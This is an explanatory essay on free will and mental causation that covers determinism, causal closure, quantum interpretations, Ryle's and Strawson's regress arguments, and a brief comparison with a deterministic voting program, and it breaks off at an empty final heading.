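# How a decision can move a body in a physical world: determinism, mental causation and artificial agents

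## What is the puzzle about how a decision moves the body?

In philosophy, free will is the power to control what one chooses and does. Mental causation is the influence of thoughts, decisions and other mental states on the physical world, including the body. Any deliberate movement raises questions about both. Suppose the chair of a committee calls for votes in favour of a motion. One member thinks it over, decides to support it, and her arm goes up. Most people would explain the movement by citing her decision. A physiologist could explain it by citing the muscle fibres, the nerves that made them contract and the brain activity that drove the nerves, and may never need to mention a decision.

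It is hard to say how both answers can be right, or whether the vote is still up to her if the physiologist is right. Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions in two literatures, on free will and on mental causation. In *Free Will and Mental Quausation*, Bernstein and Wilson (2016) point out that the two have developed largely independently, although a free choice is itself a mental event that seems to have effects.

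### The puzzle in steps

Applied to the voter, the puzzle runs as follows.

1. The voter raised her arm (as opposed to the arm merely going up) only if her decision brought the movement about.
2. Her decision was an event. At one moment she had not decided, and a little later she had.
3. An event either has a cause or has none.
4. If the decision had a cause, the cause was either a further decision of hers or something else.
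5. If it was something else, its own causes lead back sooner or later to events she did not choose, such as her upbringing or the state of the world before her birth.
6. So either (a) the decision came from earlier events that she did not choose, or (b) a further decision started it, or (c) it had no cause.

None of these looks like a decision that is up to her. On (a), she seems to be a place that a chain of causes passes through. On (b), the same question arises about the further decision, and then about the one before that. John Locke made this point in 1690 against people who ask whether a man can will what he wills. He wrote that they must suppose "one will to determine the acts of another", and so on to infinity (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will). On (c), the decision is an accident that befell her, and an arm that went up by chance would hardly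 count as a vote. According to The Information Philosopher's *The Standard Argument Against Free Will*, if chance causes our actions, "we lack control".

The steps are open to dispute. Branch (b) is a problem only if a choice needs an earlier choice to start it. Step 5 assumes that the cause of a decision is always an event or state with a history of its own. In 1788, Thomas Reid held instead that the person causes a free decision. This view is now called agent causation because the cause is the agent as such, not any event or state within the agent.

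Branch (a) also includes causes that do not guarantee their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports general agreement that every event might have a cause even if some events lack a *sufficient* cause, one that guarantees them. The voter's reasons could then have caused her decision while leaving some chance that she would keep her hand in her lap.

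### Fixity, exclusion and origination

People who raise the puzzle may have any of three worries in mind, and answering one can leave the other two unresolved.

Fixity is the worry that only one outcome was possible. It depends on determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If determinism is true, a full description of the world a century before the meeting, combined with the laws, entails that the voter's arm goes up. The worry also assumes that an action is free only if the person could have acted otherwise, as List and Menzies (2017) spell out in *My brain made me do it*. If determinism removes the ability to act otherwise, then a deterministic world contains no free actions.

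In a deterministic world, the past and the laws settle what the voter decides, but her arm can still go up because she decides to raise it, and would have stayed down if she had decided not to. The *Arguments for Incompatibilism* entry describes a common first response to determinism, that the arm would have gone up whatever she decided, which overlooks this dependence. Determinism also does not imply that anybody could predict the vote. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains, the past and the laws might entail a future that no human being can work out.

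Exclusion is the worry that neural activity causes the movement without any contribution from the decision. The argument assumes causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (or, if there is chance, has its probability fixed by physical causes). It also assumes that an event with one sufficient cause does not have another, special cases aside. The rising of the arm is a physical event. If nerve and muscle activity is enough to produce it, and the decision is distinct from that activity, the decision seems to play no part in causing it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave this argument its best-known form.

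The puzzle does not depend on determinism. List and Menzies stress that their closure premise covers only effects that have causes, so it is consistent with a world in which some events have no cause. Probabilistic causation does not do much to solve the puzzle either. Suppose the state of the voter's brain gave her arm a 90 per cent chance of rising and a 10 per cent chance of staying down. Her action would not be fixed in advance, but the brain state alone would set the odds, so her decision would still seem to play no causal role.

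The worry about determinism can also arise without the worry about mental causation. *Arguments for Incompatibilism* mentions possible worlds in which minds are non-physical but obey deterministic laws. In such a world, a voter's decision could move her arm by doing something no neuron did, even though she had only one possible future.

Origination is the worry that nothing starts with the agent. It rests on the assumptions that the causes of the voter's decision lead back to things outside her, and that the vote is hers in the sense that matters only if it begins with her. Showing that her decision moved her arm would answer the exclusion worry but not this one. If the decision was wholly the product of her schooling, her temperament and what she had read about the motion, it still began elsewhere. Determinism would strengthen the worry, but the worry can survive without it, because a chance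 event in her grandmother's life is no more the voter's doing than a determined one.

Reference works separate fixity from origination, though not always under those names. The *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry on free will gives two common senses in which an action can be "up to" someone: she was able to choose otherwise, or she was its source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the "Consequence Argument" and the "Origination Argument" separately. List and Menzies, however, use "source" for a weaker condition, that the agent's mental states cause the action. A decision can meet that condition without originating anything.

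The three-way fork in step 6 of the numbered argument is mainly about origination, since (b) and (c) are the options left for someone who denies that the decision comes from outside. Fixity enters only if the causes in (a) were sufficient. Exclusion is an objection to the idea in step 1 that a decision can bring about a movement, and is not part of the fork. It would remain even if someone satisfactorily explained where decisions come from.

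### Elisabeth's question to Descartes

The question of how a decision can move the body is much older than neuroscience. René Descartes held that the soul is a thinking thing that takes up no space, while the body takes up space and does not think. In a letter of 6 May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how such a soul could affect the "bodily spirits", the components of the body thought to produce its overt movements, so as to bring about voluntary actions.

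In Jonathan Bennett's edition of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017), Elisabeth argues that how a thing moves depends on how much it is pushed, the manner of the push, or the surface and shape of the thing that pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and shape requires extension. An immaterial soul has no shape and cannot touch anything. If the voter's decision is an event in such a soul, it has no way to lift her arm off the table.

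Descartes replied on 21 May with a comparison to weight. People had thought of weight as a real quality, distinct from the rock that has it, and easily conceived of it moving the rock downwards without one surface pressing on another. Descartes thought they were wrong about weight, but suggested that they had misapplied a notion we have for conceiving how the soul moves the body. Elisabeth answered on 10 June that she did not see why a false idea of weight should persuade anyone that an immaterial thing can push a body. She would find it easier to concede that the soul has matter and extension.

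Stencil (2023), in *Elisabeth of Bohemia on the Soul*, argues that Elisabeth is questioning Descartes's conception of the soul in these letters more than interaction itself. Stencil also notes that she asks specifically about voluntary action, which involves control as well as causal contact. Her question is therefore closer to the voter's case than its usual name, the problem of interaction, suggests.

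Her premise about contact is less plausible now that physics recognises causes that do not work by pushing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) sets out a version of the problem that starts from closure instead. If the arm's rising already has a sufficient physical cause, a soul has nothing to add, even if it could reach the arm. The alternative is that every voluntary movement has two complete and independent causes, which most philosophers find hard to believe.

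Most philosophers have since stopped believing in the soul, and many accept physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly depends on the physical. On this view, the voter's decision is brain activity or wholly depends on it, and there is nothing odd about brain activity moving an arm.

Elisabeth's question still arises without the soul, but it is now about properties. *Mental Causation* gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but only the sound's acoustic properties break the glass. Likewise, the brain event that causes the voter's movement has electrical and chemical properties and is also a decision to support the motion. The muscles respond to electrical and chemical signals, so the question is whether the event's being a decision also contributes to the movement.

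Multiple realisation is an obstacle to solving the puzzle by identifying this decision with this brain state. Different physical states can carry the same mental state on different occasions or in different systems. The voter might make the same decision next month with a somewhat different pattern of neurons firing, and the colleague beside her makes it today with a different brain.

Many physicalists therefore claim only that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. If the voter had decided to abstain, something in her brain would have been different too, although countless small differences in her brain would have left her decision the same. On this view, the mind is still part of the physical world, but a decision depends on a brain state without being identical with it. The modern exclusion worry is about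 decisions understood in this way.

### The main positions and how many philosophers hold them

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can hold that the voter raised her arm freely even though the distant past and the laws of nature entailed that she would. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that incompatibilism is true and that we have free will. It follows that some choices, perhaps including the voter's, are not determined.

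Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or praise, whether or not determinism is true. If the motion was cruel, a sceptic can agree that the voter supported it knowingly and for her own reasons, and can think it worthwhile to argue with her, but still deny that she deserves to suffer for it. Pereboom, in *Free Will*, distinguishes present-day sceptics from the older hard determinists, who denied free will because they believed determinism was true.

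Some of the disagreement comes from the term "free will". Pereboom distinguishes four senses: the ability either to act or to refrain, freedom from determination by causes beyond one's control, responsiveness to reasons, and the control that moral responsibility requires. Almost everyone agrees that people can respond to reasons, and the voter plainly did. The camps disagree about whether she could have refrained, and about the control needed for basic desert, meaning blame or praise that a person deserves just for what she did, apart from any good that blaming or praising her might do.

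The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of academic philosophers, gives a rough idea of how opinion divides. PhilPapers' *Free will* results page reports that, of the 1,758 who responded to the question on free will, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent towards libertarianism and 11.2 per cent towards there being no free will. Another 4.6 per cent were undecided, and 2.5 per cent thought the question too unclear to answer. Opinion had changed little since the 2009 survey. In a narrower comparison of the two surveys, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 per cent and the denial of free will from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

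These figures should be read with some caution, because about 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey and the question doesn't specify which sense of free will is meant. The question also doesn't cover exclusion. A philosopher who chooses "compatibilism" has taken a view on free will and determinism, but may have no view on how a decision that depends on neurons can lift an arm.

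### The same puzzle in a computer

The puzzle is easier to see in a computer-based agent. Suppose that, instead of the voter, a program reads the motion, compares it with its owner's instructions and casts a vote. Its developers can record every computing step between the text and the vote, and they can often restore the same starting state and get the same vote again. Even when the program appears to use chance, it commonly uses a number generator whose output follows from a starting number. The circuits account for each step and leave no gap for a decision to fill, and the program chose neither its code nor its training. One can still hope that the missing ingredient is in some unmeasured part of a human voter's brain, but a fully recorded program leaves little room for that hope. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, grants that looking for free will in a digital computer may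 seem far-fetched. But the voter is made of cells, and List quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of each cell as "a mindless mechanism". If mindless parts were enough to rule out choice in the program, they would rule it out in the voter too.

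## Do physical laws fix every event in the body?

Two theses could support the idea that physics settles what the voter's arm will do. Determinism is about how many futures the present allows, and causal closure is about what kinds of causes physical events have. Neither implies the other, and different evidence supports each.

### What determinism requires

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave determinism its classic statement in the early nineteenth century. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. If it could also do the calculations, "nothing would be uncertain" to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism without such an intelligence. Determinism is true if the world has a completely definite state at any given time, some laws of nature hold at all places and times, and the state and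 the laws together logically entail everything that happens later.

The state must include the whole world. The entry gives the example of a woman who stays outside a little longer because the star Sirius catches her eye. The light she saw had not yet entered the solar system a month earlier, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have entailed what she did.

Unpredictable behaviour is not evidence against determinism. On an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, two shots that start in almost the same direction follow very different paths after a few bounces, although Newton's laws fix both paths exactly. Systems this sensitive to their starting conditions are called chaotic. Someone who checked the table every thirty seconds and recorded only which quarter the ball was in would see a sequence that looked random.

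The worry that physical laws fix our movements can remain even if determinism is strictly false. The entry describes a world that runs deterministically except that, once every thousand years, particles appear from nothing somewhere in a region with a radius of a thousand light years. A voter who lived and died between two such events would have as much reason to worry as one in a fully deterministic world, because her worry depends on whether the processes that lead to her movement involve any chance.

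### Norton's dome

Newton's mechanics is the usual model of a deterministic theory, but it does not always allow only one future. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, describes a simple exception. A point-like object of unit mass sits at rest on top of a frictionless dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height of (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This shape makes the outward force on the object equal to the square root of *r*, so Newton's second law gives

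d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*.

One solution is that *r* stays at zero and the object never moves. But for any time *T*, another solution is that *r* is zero until *T* and equals (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 afterwards. Differentiating that expression twice gives (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is the square root of *r*, as the equation requires. The object can therefore sit still for any length of time and then slide off in any direction without being pushed. Newton's laws do not give a probability for when it will move.

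Some critics want to add a mathematical condition to Newton's theory that guarantees a unique solution. Norton replies that the known condition may be too strong and exclude unobjectionable systems, while simply requiring determinism would not determine which of the competing motions is correct. Others object that the dome is idealised, since a surface that deformed at all under the object would lose the necessary shape at the top. Norton accepts that no such dome could exist, because quantum mechanics rules out placing an object exactly at rest at an exact point. The example undermines the argument that arms and brains must be deterministic because they obey Newton's laws, but it gives no reason to think that any real arm moves like the object on the dome.

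### Quantum theory with and without chance

Quantum theory describes a physical system by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probabilities of different measurement results. The wave function changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which involves no chance. But the wave function usually covers several possible results, while a measurement yields only one. Whether the theory is deterministic depends on what happens during a measurement.

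On collapse readings, the wave function jumps at random to one of the possible results. Nothing about a radium atom, for example, settles when it will decay. On the reading that Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, often called "many worlds", the wave function never jumps, and every result occurs in its own branch of reality. This reading is deterministic, but if the vote depended on a quantum event, the one possible future would contain both a branch in which the voter's arm goes up and a branch in which it stays down.

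David Bohm's theory of 1952 is deterministic in a more familiar way. Particles have exact positions at all times, and a second equation, the guiding equation, determines how the wave function moves them. The theory uses probabilities only because nobody knows exactly where the particles started.

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, reject both deterministic readings. They write that a theorem John Bell proved in 1964 seems to rule out "hidden variables" such as Bohm's exact positions. Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, calls this common claim false and notes that Bell was a determinist of Bohm's kind. Balaguer is right, because the theorem allows theories in which distant events can influence each other instantly, and Bohm's is one. A better objection, which *Causal Determinism* credits to David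 Wallace, is that nobody has yet extended Bohm's theory to cover all of modern particle physics. One attempt, by Bell, reintroduces chance.

Potter and colleagues object that Everett's theory does not explain why we experience only one result. Everett's defenders can answer that the theory leads us to expect this, because each branch contains an observer who sees one result.

### Why experiments have not decided the matter

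Bohm showed that his theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics if the particles' starting positions follow a suitable statistical pattern. In that case, no measurement that both theories cover could favour one over the other.

An experiment reported in *Nature* in 2025 seemed to challenge this. Sharoglazova and colleagues trapped light between mirrors in two parallel channels and studied a region that a classical particle would lack the energy to enter. From the way the light spread between the channels, they inferred that the particles in this region were moving at high speed. They calculated that Bohm's guiding equation gave these particles a speed of zero.

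Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, reply that the experimenters inferred the speed from the share of particles in each channel, and that Bohm's theory predicts the same shares as standard quantum mechanics. They argue that the zero velocity comes from treating the light as a perfectly steady wave that never leaks out through the mirrors. With leakage included, they estimate a Bohmian velocity of about 30 kilometres per second. This is still far below the inferred speeds of around 1,000 kilometres per second, which they regard as a different quantity. *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025) maintains that the mismatch remains. The dispute is about whether the inferred speed is the speed of a particle, and it does not provide a measurement result that standard quantum mechanics predicts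 correctly and Bohm's theory gets wrong.

Some collapse theories are easier to test because they alter the Schrödinger equation. The random process they add would jostle charged particles and make them give off faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for these X-rays with a detector containing 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon in an underground laboratory in Italy. For one leading model, they tightened the previous limits a hundredfold and excluded the originally proposed values of its parameters for the first time. Other values remain possible, and the textbook version of collapse specifies no mechanism to test. The failure to find the X-rays does not show that determinism is true, although finding them would have been strong evidence of chance in nature.

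### The argument from imprecision

Potter and colleagues also make an argument against determinism that does not depend on isolated quantum jumps. Determinism requires the world to have a completely definite state. But the exact value of a physical quantity would typically need infinitely many decimal places, and so infinite information, and a finite region can hold only a limited amount. They conclude that the value is undefined beyond some decimal place. In a chaotic system, even decimal places that far along eventually make a large difference. One simulation of three black holes was sensitive to differences smaller than the Planck length, which the paper describes as the smallest possible subdivision of space. If the brain is also chaotic, its present state does not fully determine its future.

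The weak step in the argument is inferring a gap in the facts from a limit on stored information. A follower of Bohm can say that particles have exact positions that nobody could record or extract, and a follower of Everett can say that the exact state of the world is its wave function. *Causal Determinism* adds that classical chaos is hard to find in the Schrödinger equation, and that it is far from obvious that nature contains truly chaotic systems rather than approximately chaotic ones. The argument does show that the theory assumes the definite state used to define determinism, and that nobody has observed such a state.

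### The case for causal closure

Causal closure could be true on any of these readings. The exclusion worry requires closure only for events in the human body.

One traditional argument for closure appeals to the conservation of energy. If a soul moved the voter's arm, new energy would have to appear in her brain, which would violate conservation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation lists several weaknesses in this argument. Conservation laws do not limit the kinds of energy that can exist, so there could be a mental kind as long as gains in one place matched losses in another. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the total.

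Averill and Keating (1981) raised a more general problem. The argument needs a law weak enough for physicists to have confirmed it and strong enough to rule out a soul's influence, and they found that no candidate was both. Experiments support the law that energy stays constant in a system that nothing outside affects, but the dispute is about whether a soul affects the brain from outside.

Conservation laws limit what can happen, but even a law that holds without exception doesn't always determine a single outcome. The object on Norton's dome has the same total energy whether it stays at the top or slides off, because it gains as much kinetic energy as it loses in potential energy.

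The no-gap argument, which David Papineau and Andrew Melnyk have defended, is more persuasive. Physicists have identified the causes of a huge range of events without ever having to include a distinct mental force. Their account still has gaps, but the record suggests that physical causes will fill them. Melnyk makes the same case for physiology. A physiologist who traces the voter's movement back from muscle to nerve to brain finds electrical and chemical causes at each stage that anyone has studied closely.

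This is an argument from past success, so its strength depends on how similar the unexamined cases are to the examined ones. It is very strong for muscle contraction and nerve conduction, but weaker for a whole deliberate decision, because nobody has traced every cause of one. Still, the cells involved in deciding are of the same general kind as those physiologists have studied in detail, and nothing known about them has required a new force to explain it.

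### Who denies closure

Some philosophers think the sciences count against closure. Robin Hendry finds signs in chemistry of "downward causation", in which a whole affects the behaviour of its parts. Henry Stapp argues that quantum physics leaves causal gaps in the physical world, which the mental fills. Emergentists, who hold that complex systems have new causal powers, deny closure on scientific grounds or because of the experience of acting. Lynne Rudder Baker would give up closure if it conflicts with the ordinary and scientific practice of explaining behaviour by people's thoughts.

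Stapp's gaps exist only if the deterministic readings are wrong. Baker's argument works only if closure conflicts with explanations that cite decisions, and many physicalists deny this conflict.

Runyan's *Including or Excluding Free Will* challenges the version of closure that allows for chance. The best models of the nervous system give only probabilities. Runyan infers that the models leave out at least one cause, or that the events they describe are not fixed at every moment, or both. The missing cause might be the person, acting as a whole. Runyan concludes that closure lacks empirical support.

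That conclusion is too strong, because the models would also be probabilistic if the only causes they left out were physical, such as the activity of unrecorded neurons, or if physical states fixed only the probabilities of events. The models' errors are compatible with closure and with its denial, so the no-gap argument still makes closure the more plausible view. Potter and colleagues argue instead that low-level laws do not fully determine what happens, and that the way a living thing is organised helps to determine it. But the organisation of a brain is itself a physical fact, so its influence is compatible with closure unless it changes the probabilities that the complete physical state gives.

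### Noise in neurons

Neurons signal one another by releasing chemicals called transmitters at junctions called synapses. An arriving nerve impulse sometimes fails to trigger a release, and sometimes a release happens without an impulse. Balaguer quotes a textbook by Dayan and Abbott that describes transmitter release as "a stochastic process", meaning one that scientists can describe only by probabilities. The same stimulus also produces different sequences of impulses on different occasions. Part of this variation comes from ion channels, tiny gates that let charged particles in and out of the cell.

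Neuroscientists can treat these events as random without deciding whether they are truly random. Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody knows how much of the noise comes from amplified quantum events and how much from the ordinary motion of molecules, which could be deterministic. Another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, called this a question for physics.

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the brain's warm, wet surroundings would destroy any quantum superposition of neurons (a state combining, say, firing and not firing) within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take at least 10⁻³ seconds to do anything, ten billion times longer. This is a problem for theories that treat the brain as a quantum computer. But Balaguer points out that a much smaller random event, involving a few particles, could still affect whether a synapse releases its transmitter.

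Potter and colleagues, who want the future to be open, report little evidence that single quantum events can generally affect whether a neuron fires, and no evidence that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to one neuron firing once. Brain circuits often work in a way that makes such details unimportant. Large numbers of random events can also average out, as they do in a gas whose temperature stays steady while its molecules move about. If the voter has firmly decided to raise her hand, one failed release at a synapse will almost certainly not stop her.

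The combined noise of many neurons may not average out. Potter and colleagues cite evidence that brain activity resembles turbulence, in which small disturbances can grow. Noise might then affect when the voter's arm rises or, if she is torn between two options, whether it rises at all. Nobody has shown or ruled out that quantum chance does this in a real decision.

### If physical causes fix the chances

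Suppose that the noise is true chance and that it does reach the voter's arm. Let *P* be the complete physical state of the world just before the movement, and let *M* be any non-physical factor that someone might want to add. In its probabilistic form, closure implies that

Pr(arm rises, given *P* and *M*) = Pr(arm rises, given *P*).

Once the physical state *P* is given, adding *M* doesn't change the probability that the arm will rise. Fixity is no longer a worry, because the arm might have stayed down. But the exclusion worry remains, because *P* already sets that probability without any decision distinct from *P*. The origination worry remains too, because the voter controlled neither the earlier states that led to *P* nor the chance events along the way.

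Whether chance could still help to make a choice free is a separate question. To answer the exclusion worry through physics, someone would have to show that decisions change the odds that the physical state sets, not just that chance occurs in the brain. In simple systems, quantum theory predicts very accurately how often each result occurs, but nobody has been able to test this in a brain that is making a decision.

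## Must a choice be started by another choice?

If neither chance nor fixed causes in the brain make the voter the source of her decision, perhaps she becomes its source by choosing it. The brief objection in the numbered version of the puzzle was that this earlier choice would need a choice behind it too. Two well-known arguments use this kind of regress. Gilbert Ryle's is about what makes a movement voluntary, and Galen Strawson's is about what makes a person responsible. Philosophers have found a way to stop Ryle's regress, but it does not stop Strawson's.

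### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the theory that a movement is voluntary because an inner act of will, or "volition", caused it. Applied to the voter, his argument runs as follows.

1. The voter raised her arm voluntarily only if a volition caused the movement.
2. The volition was itself either voluntary or not.
3. If she could not help having the volition, it would be absurd to call the movement voluntary.
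4. If the volition was voluntary, then by the standard in step 1 an earlier volition caused it.
5. The same is true of the earlier volition, and so on without end.

Someone might object that step 4 takes a test meant for bodily movements and applies it to an act of mind. Ryle replied that people also do purely mental things resolutely or wickedly, so if volitions explain resoluteness and wickedness, they have to explain them in mental acts too. He also considered the suggestion that a volition is the wrong sort of thing to be voluntary or involuntary. In that case, he thought, it could not be virtuous or wicked either, which would embarrass moralists who rest their judgements on volitions.

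Replacing volitions with ordinary choices does not help. Most voluntary actions do not follow a period of indecision. The voter did weigh the motion before making up her mind, but a colleague who has always favoured it votes just as voluntarily without deliberating. And if a choice must itself be voluntary, by the same test it would need "a prior choice to choose".

Thomas Hobbes and Jonathan Edwards made arguments similar to Locke's complaint about one will determining the acts of another. Hobbes, in a dispute with Bishop John Bramhall that began in 1645, accepted that a man can be free to do something if he wills, but thought it absurd to say that he can will if he wills. Edwards, in *Freedom of the Will* (1754), attacked the view that the will is free only if it determines its own acts. He took this to mean that a choice is free only if an earlier choice determined it. He argued that no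 earlier choice could have determined the first one in the series, since it would then not be the first. By this definition, the first choice was therefore not free, and neither was anything that followed from it.

Hobbes, Locke and Edwards all took freedom to be the power to do as one wills, however one came to will it. Ryle instead thought it was a mistake to look for a special cause that makes a movement voluntary. For example, we decide whether a boy is at fault for tying a granny knot rather than a reef knot without looking for a volition. We find out whether he had learned to tie reef knots and whether force, panic or numb fingers got in his way.

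### The case for volitions

Volitionists, such as Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann, still hold that acts of will are the source of all action. They can answer that Ryle's argument assumes, without proving it, that a volition needs something else to make it an act. On their view, a movement is an action because a volition caused it, but a volition is an act in its own right. Explanations often end this way, as when sugar makes tea sweet but needs no further sugar to be sweet itself. Volitionism also fits the case of a person who does not know that her arm is paralysed, tries to raise it and is surprised that nothing happens. She seems to have done all that was up to her.

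This is a good reply to the regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* agrees that the objection arguably begs the question. But chemistry can explain why sugar is sweet, whereas volitionists treat a volition's active character as basic. They say that the voter wills her arm to rise, but not what makes her willing something she controls. They also hold that volitions are uncaused, which is hard to accept if volitions are brain events or depend on them.

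### Strawson's Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends what he calls the Basic Argument. Its shortest version starts from the premise that nothing can be the cause of itself. To be truly responsible for what she does, a person would have to be the cause of herself in certain mental respects, so the argument concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything.

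1. She voted for a reason, and what a person does for a reason depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for her vote, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that led to it.
3. For that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. But she could make a reasoned choice of that kind only if she already had some principles of choice, P1, such as values or ideals.
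5. To be responsible for the choice, she must be responsible for having P1, and so must have chosen P1 in the light of earlier principles, P2.
6. The same is true of P2, so she would have to complete an infinite series of choices.

Strawson grants that people can change themselves. The voter may have spent years trying to become less selfish. But her wish to change, and how far she succeeded, came from her heredity and earlier experience. If chance also played a part, she was not responsible for that either, so the argument works whether or not determinism is true.

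Strawson uses "truly" responsible to mean responsible in a way that would make it at least intelligible that punishing people in hell or rewarding them in heaven could be just. Readers can understand this idea without believing in either place. He thinks people also feel responsible in this way in everyday life. Someone on the way to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note meets a charity collector outside the shop, and it seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her. Strawson says she will still feel ultimately responsible for her choice even if she believes in determinism or accepts the Basic Argument.

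In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick describes the argument's target more broadly, as any responsibility robust enough to ground our moral practices. This difference matters because many people could give up the idea that anyone deserves hell, but fewer would stop thinking that a cruel colleague deserves blame.

### How the causal theory stops Ryle's regress

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that a person's reasons could not cause her actions. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, with a 1963 paper. The view he defended is now called the causal theory of action.

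The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out its two central claims: that a person who acts for a reason has a desire for some end and a belief that the action will serve it, and that these two states cause the action. The voter wants the motion to pass and believes that raising her arm will count as a vote for it. Her arm going up is an action because that desire and belief caused it. If her arm also knocks over a colleague's coffee, spilling the coffee is something she did, though not intentionally. On Davidson's view, "raising her arm" and "spilling the coffee" describe the same movement.

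Davidson's main argument for the second claim is that a person can have a reason, and act in a way that fits it, without acting *for* that reason. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson held that the difference must be that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for cream soda did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain the difference in some other way, a task now known as Davidson's Challenge.

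Ryle's regress arises only if each act must come from an earlier act. On the causal theory, an action comes from a desire and a belief, which are states. The voter doesn't perform her desire for the motion to pass, so the theory doesn't require an act of will to produce that desire. Something must still explain why her arm goes up at that moment, but it can be an event that isn't an act of will, such as hearing the chair call for votes. Davidson considered the idea that a person either causes the cause of her action, which starts a regress, or is its helpless victim. He replied that there is a third possibility, because some causes are nobody's doing, and a person's own reasons can be among them.

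Most causal theorists now add intentions to the account. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone who wants clean teeth, and believes that this requires a trip to the dentist, will not go until she intends to. An intention is also a state, but people often form intentions by deciding, and deciding looks like an act.

On Alfred Mele's account of decisions, one choice does not need another to start it. The voter intended to settle how to vote, without already intending to decide in favour of the motion. Her decision counts as an act because the intention to settle how to vote led to it. She need not have decided to form that intention, since the chair's call may have been enough to produce it. Defenders of agent causation stop the regress differently, by making the person herself the cause.

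The exclusion worry casts doubt on the causal theory's assumption that mental states can cause movements. Even if that assumption is true, the theory does not answer Strawson's Basic Argument. The argument's first premise is that what a person does for a reason depends on her mental condition, and the causal theory explains in more detail how it does. Strawson can accept that the voter's desires and beliefs are not acts and still ask whether she is responsible for having them.

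### Control without having made oneself

Compatibilists usually dispute step 2 of the Basic Argument. They hold that a person can control her actions, and be responsible for them, without being responsible for how she became who she is. Open Education Alberta's *Argument Against Free Will* describes a version of this reply in which a person can be a "mediated source" of her actions even if they trace back to the beginning of the universe. Control over other things seems to work the same way. For example, a pilot controls her aircraft even though she didn't design the aircraft or her own eyesight.

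Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Source* (2008) develops the reply with the example of a woman who hesitates outside a burning orphanage, then runs in to save a child. Suppose she would not have run in if her parents had not taught her to help others. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for denying that her parents made the decision instead of her.

One reason is that, with a different upbringing, a different person would have been standing there. This is doubtful, since we ordinarily think the same person could have had a worse upbringing. A better reason is that her upbringing affects what she does now only through what it has made her. If her parents had raised her differently and she had somehow ended up with exactly the same brain, she would still have run in. Yudkowsky's main reason is that "Events have long causal histories, not single true causes". Her parents' teaching and her own decision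 can both be causes of the rescue. Her parents didn't make the decision for her, because they never weighed this fire against her fear.

Yudkowsky also considers what it would take to be the ultimate source. Even if a person controlled everything about herself, including her past, as a novelist controls a character, that would not be enough, because the novelist's own tastes have a history. She would have to write her whole existence without it having already influenced her. A woman who travelled back in time, built herself out of atoms and arranged her own childhood would still fail, because her existing self would have shaped everything she arranged.

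Strawson agrees that nobody could meet this requirement, and concludes that nobody is truly responsible. Yudkowsky concludes that the feeling of freedom is not good evidence that we are ultimate sources. It is better understood as the feeling of being able to carry out any of several actions while still judging which to take. They therefore disagree about what responsibility requires, and the impossibility of creating oneself cannot settle that disagreement.

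Ryle's example of the knot supports the compatibilist. When we ask whether the boy is at fault, we check what he could do and what prevented him, but we never ask whether he chose his character. Strawson can answer that we stop asking too soon. He thinks ordinary people, when pressed, accept that responsibility for an action involves responsibility for the character behind it.

The compatibilist reply succeeds as a defense of control. The Basic Argument gives no reason to doubt that the voter's own reasons guided her arm, or that better reasons would have changed her vote. It is much less clear that this control is enough for her to deserve blame or praise solely because of what she did. Strawson's argument still has force against that claim, because it seems unfair to make someone suffer for a character she could not have chosen.

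### Deviant causal chains

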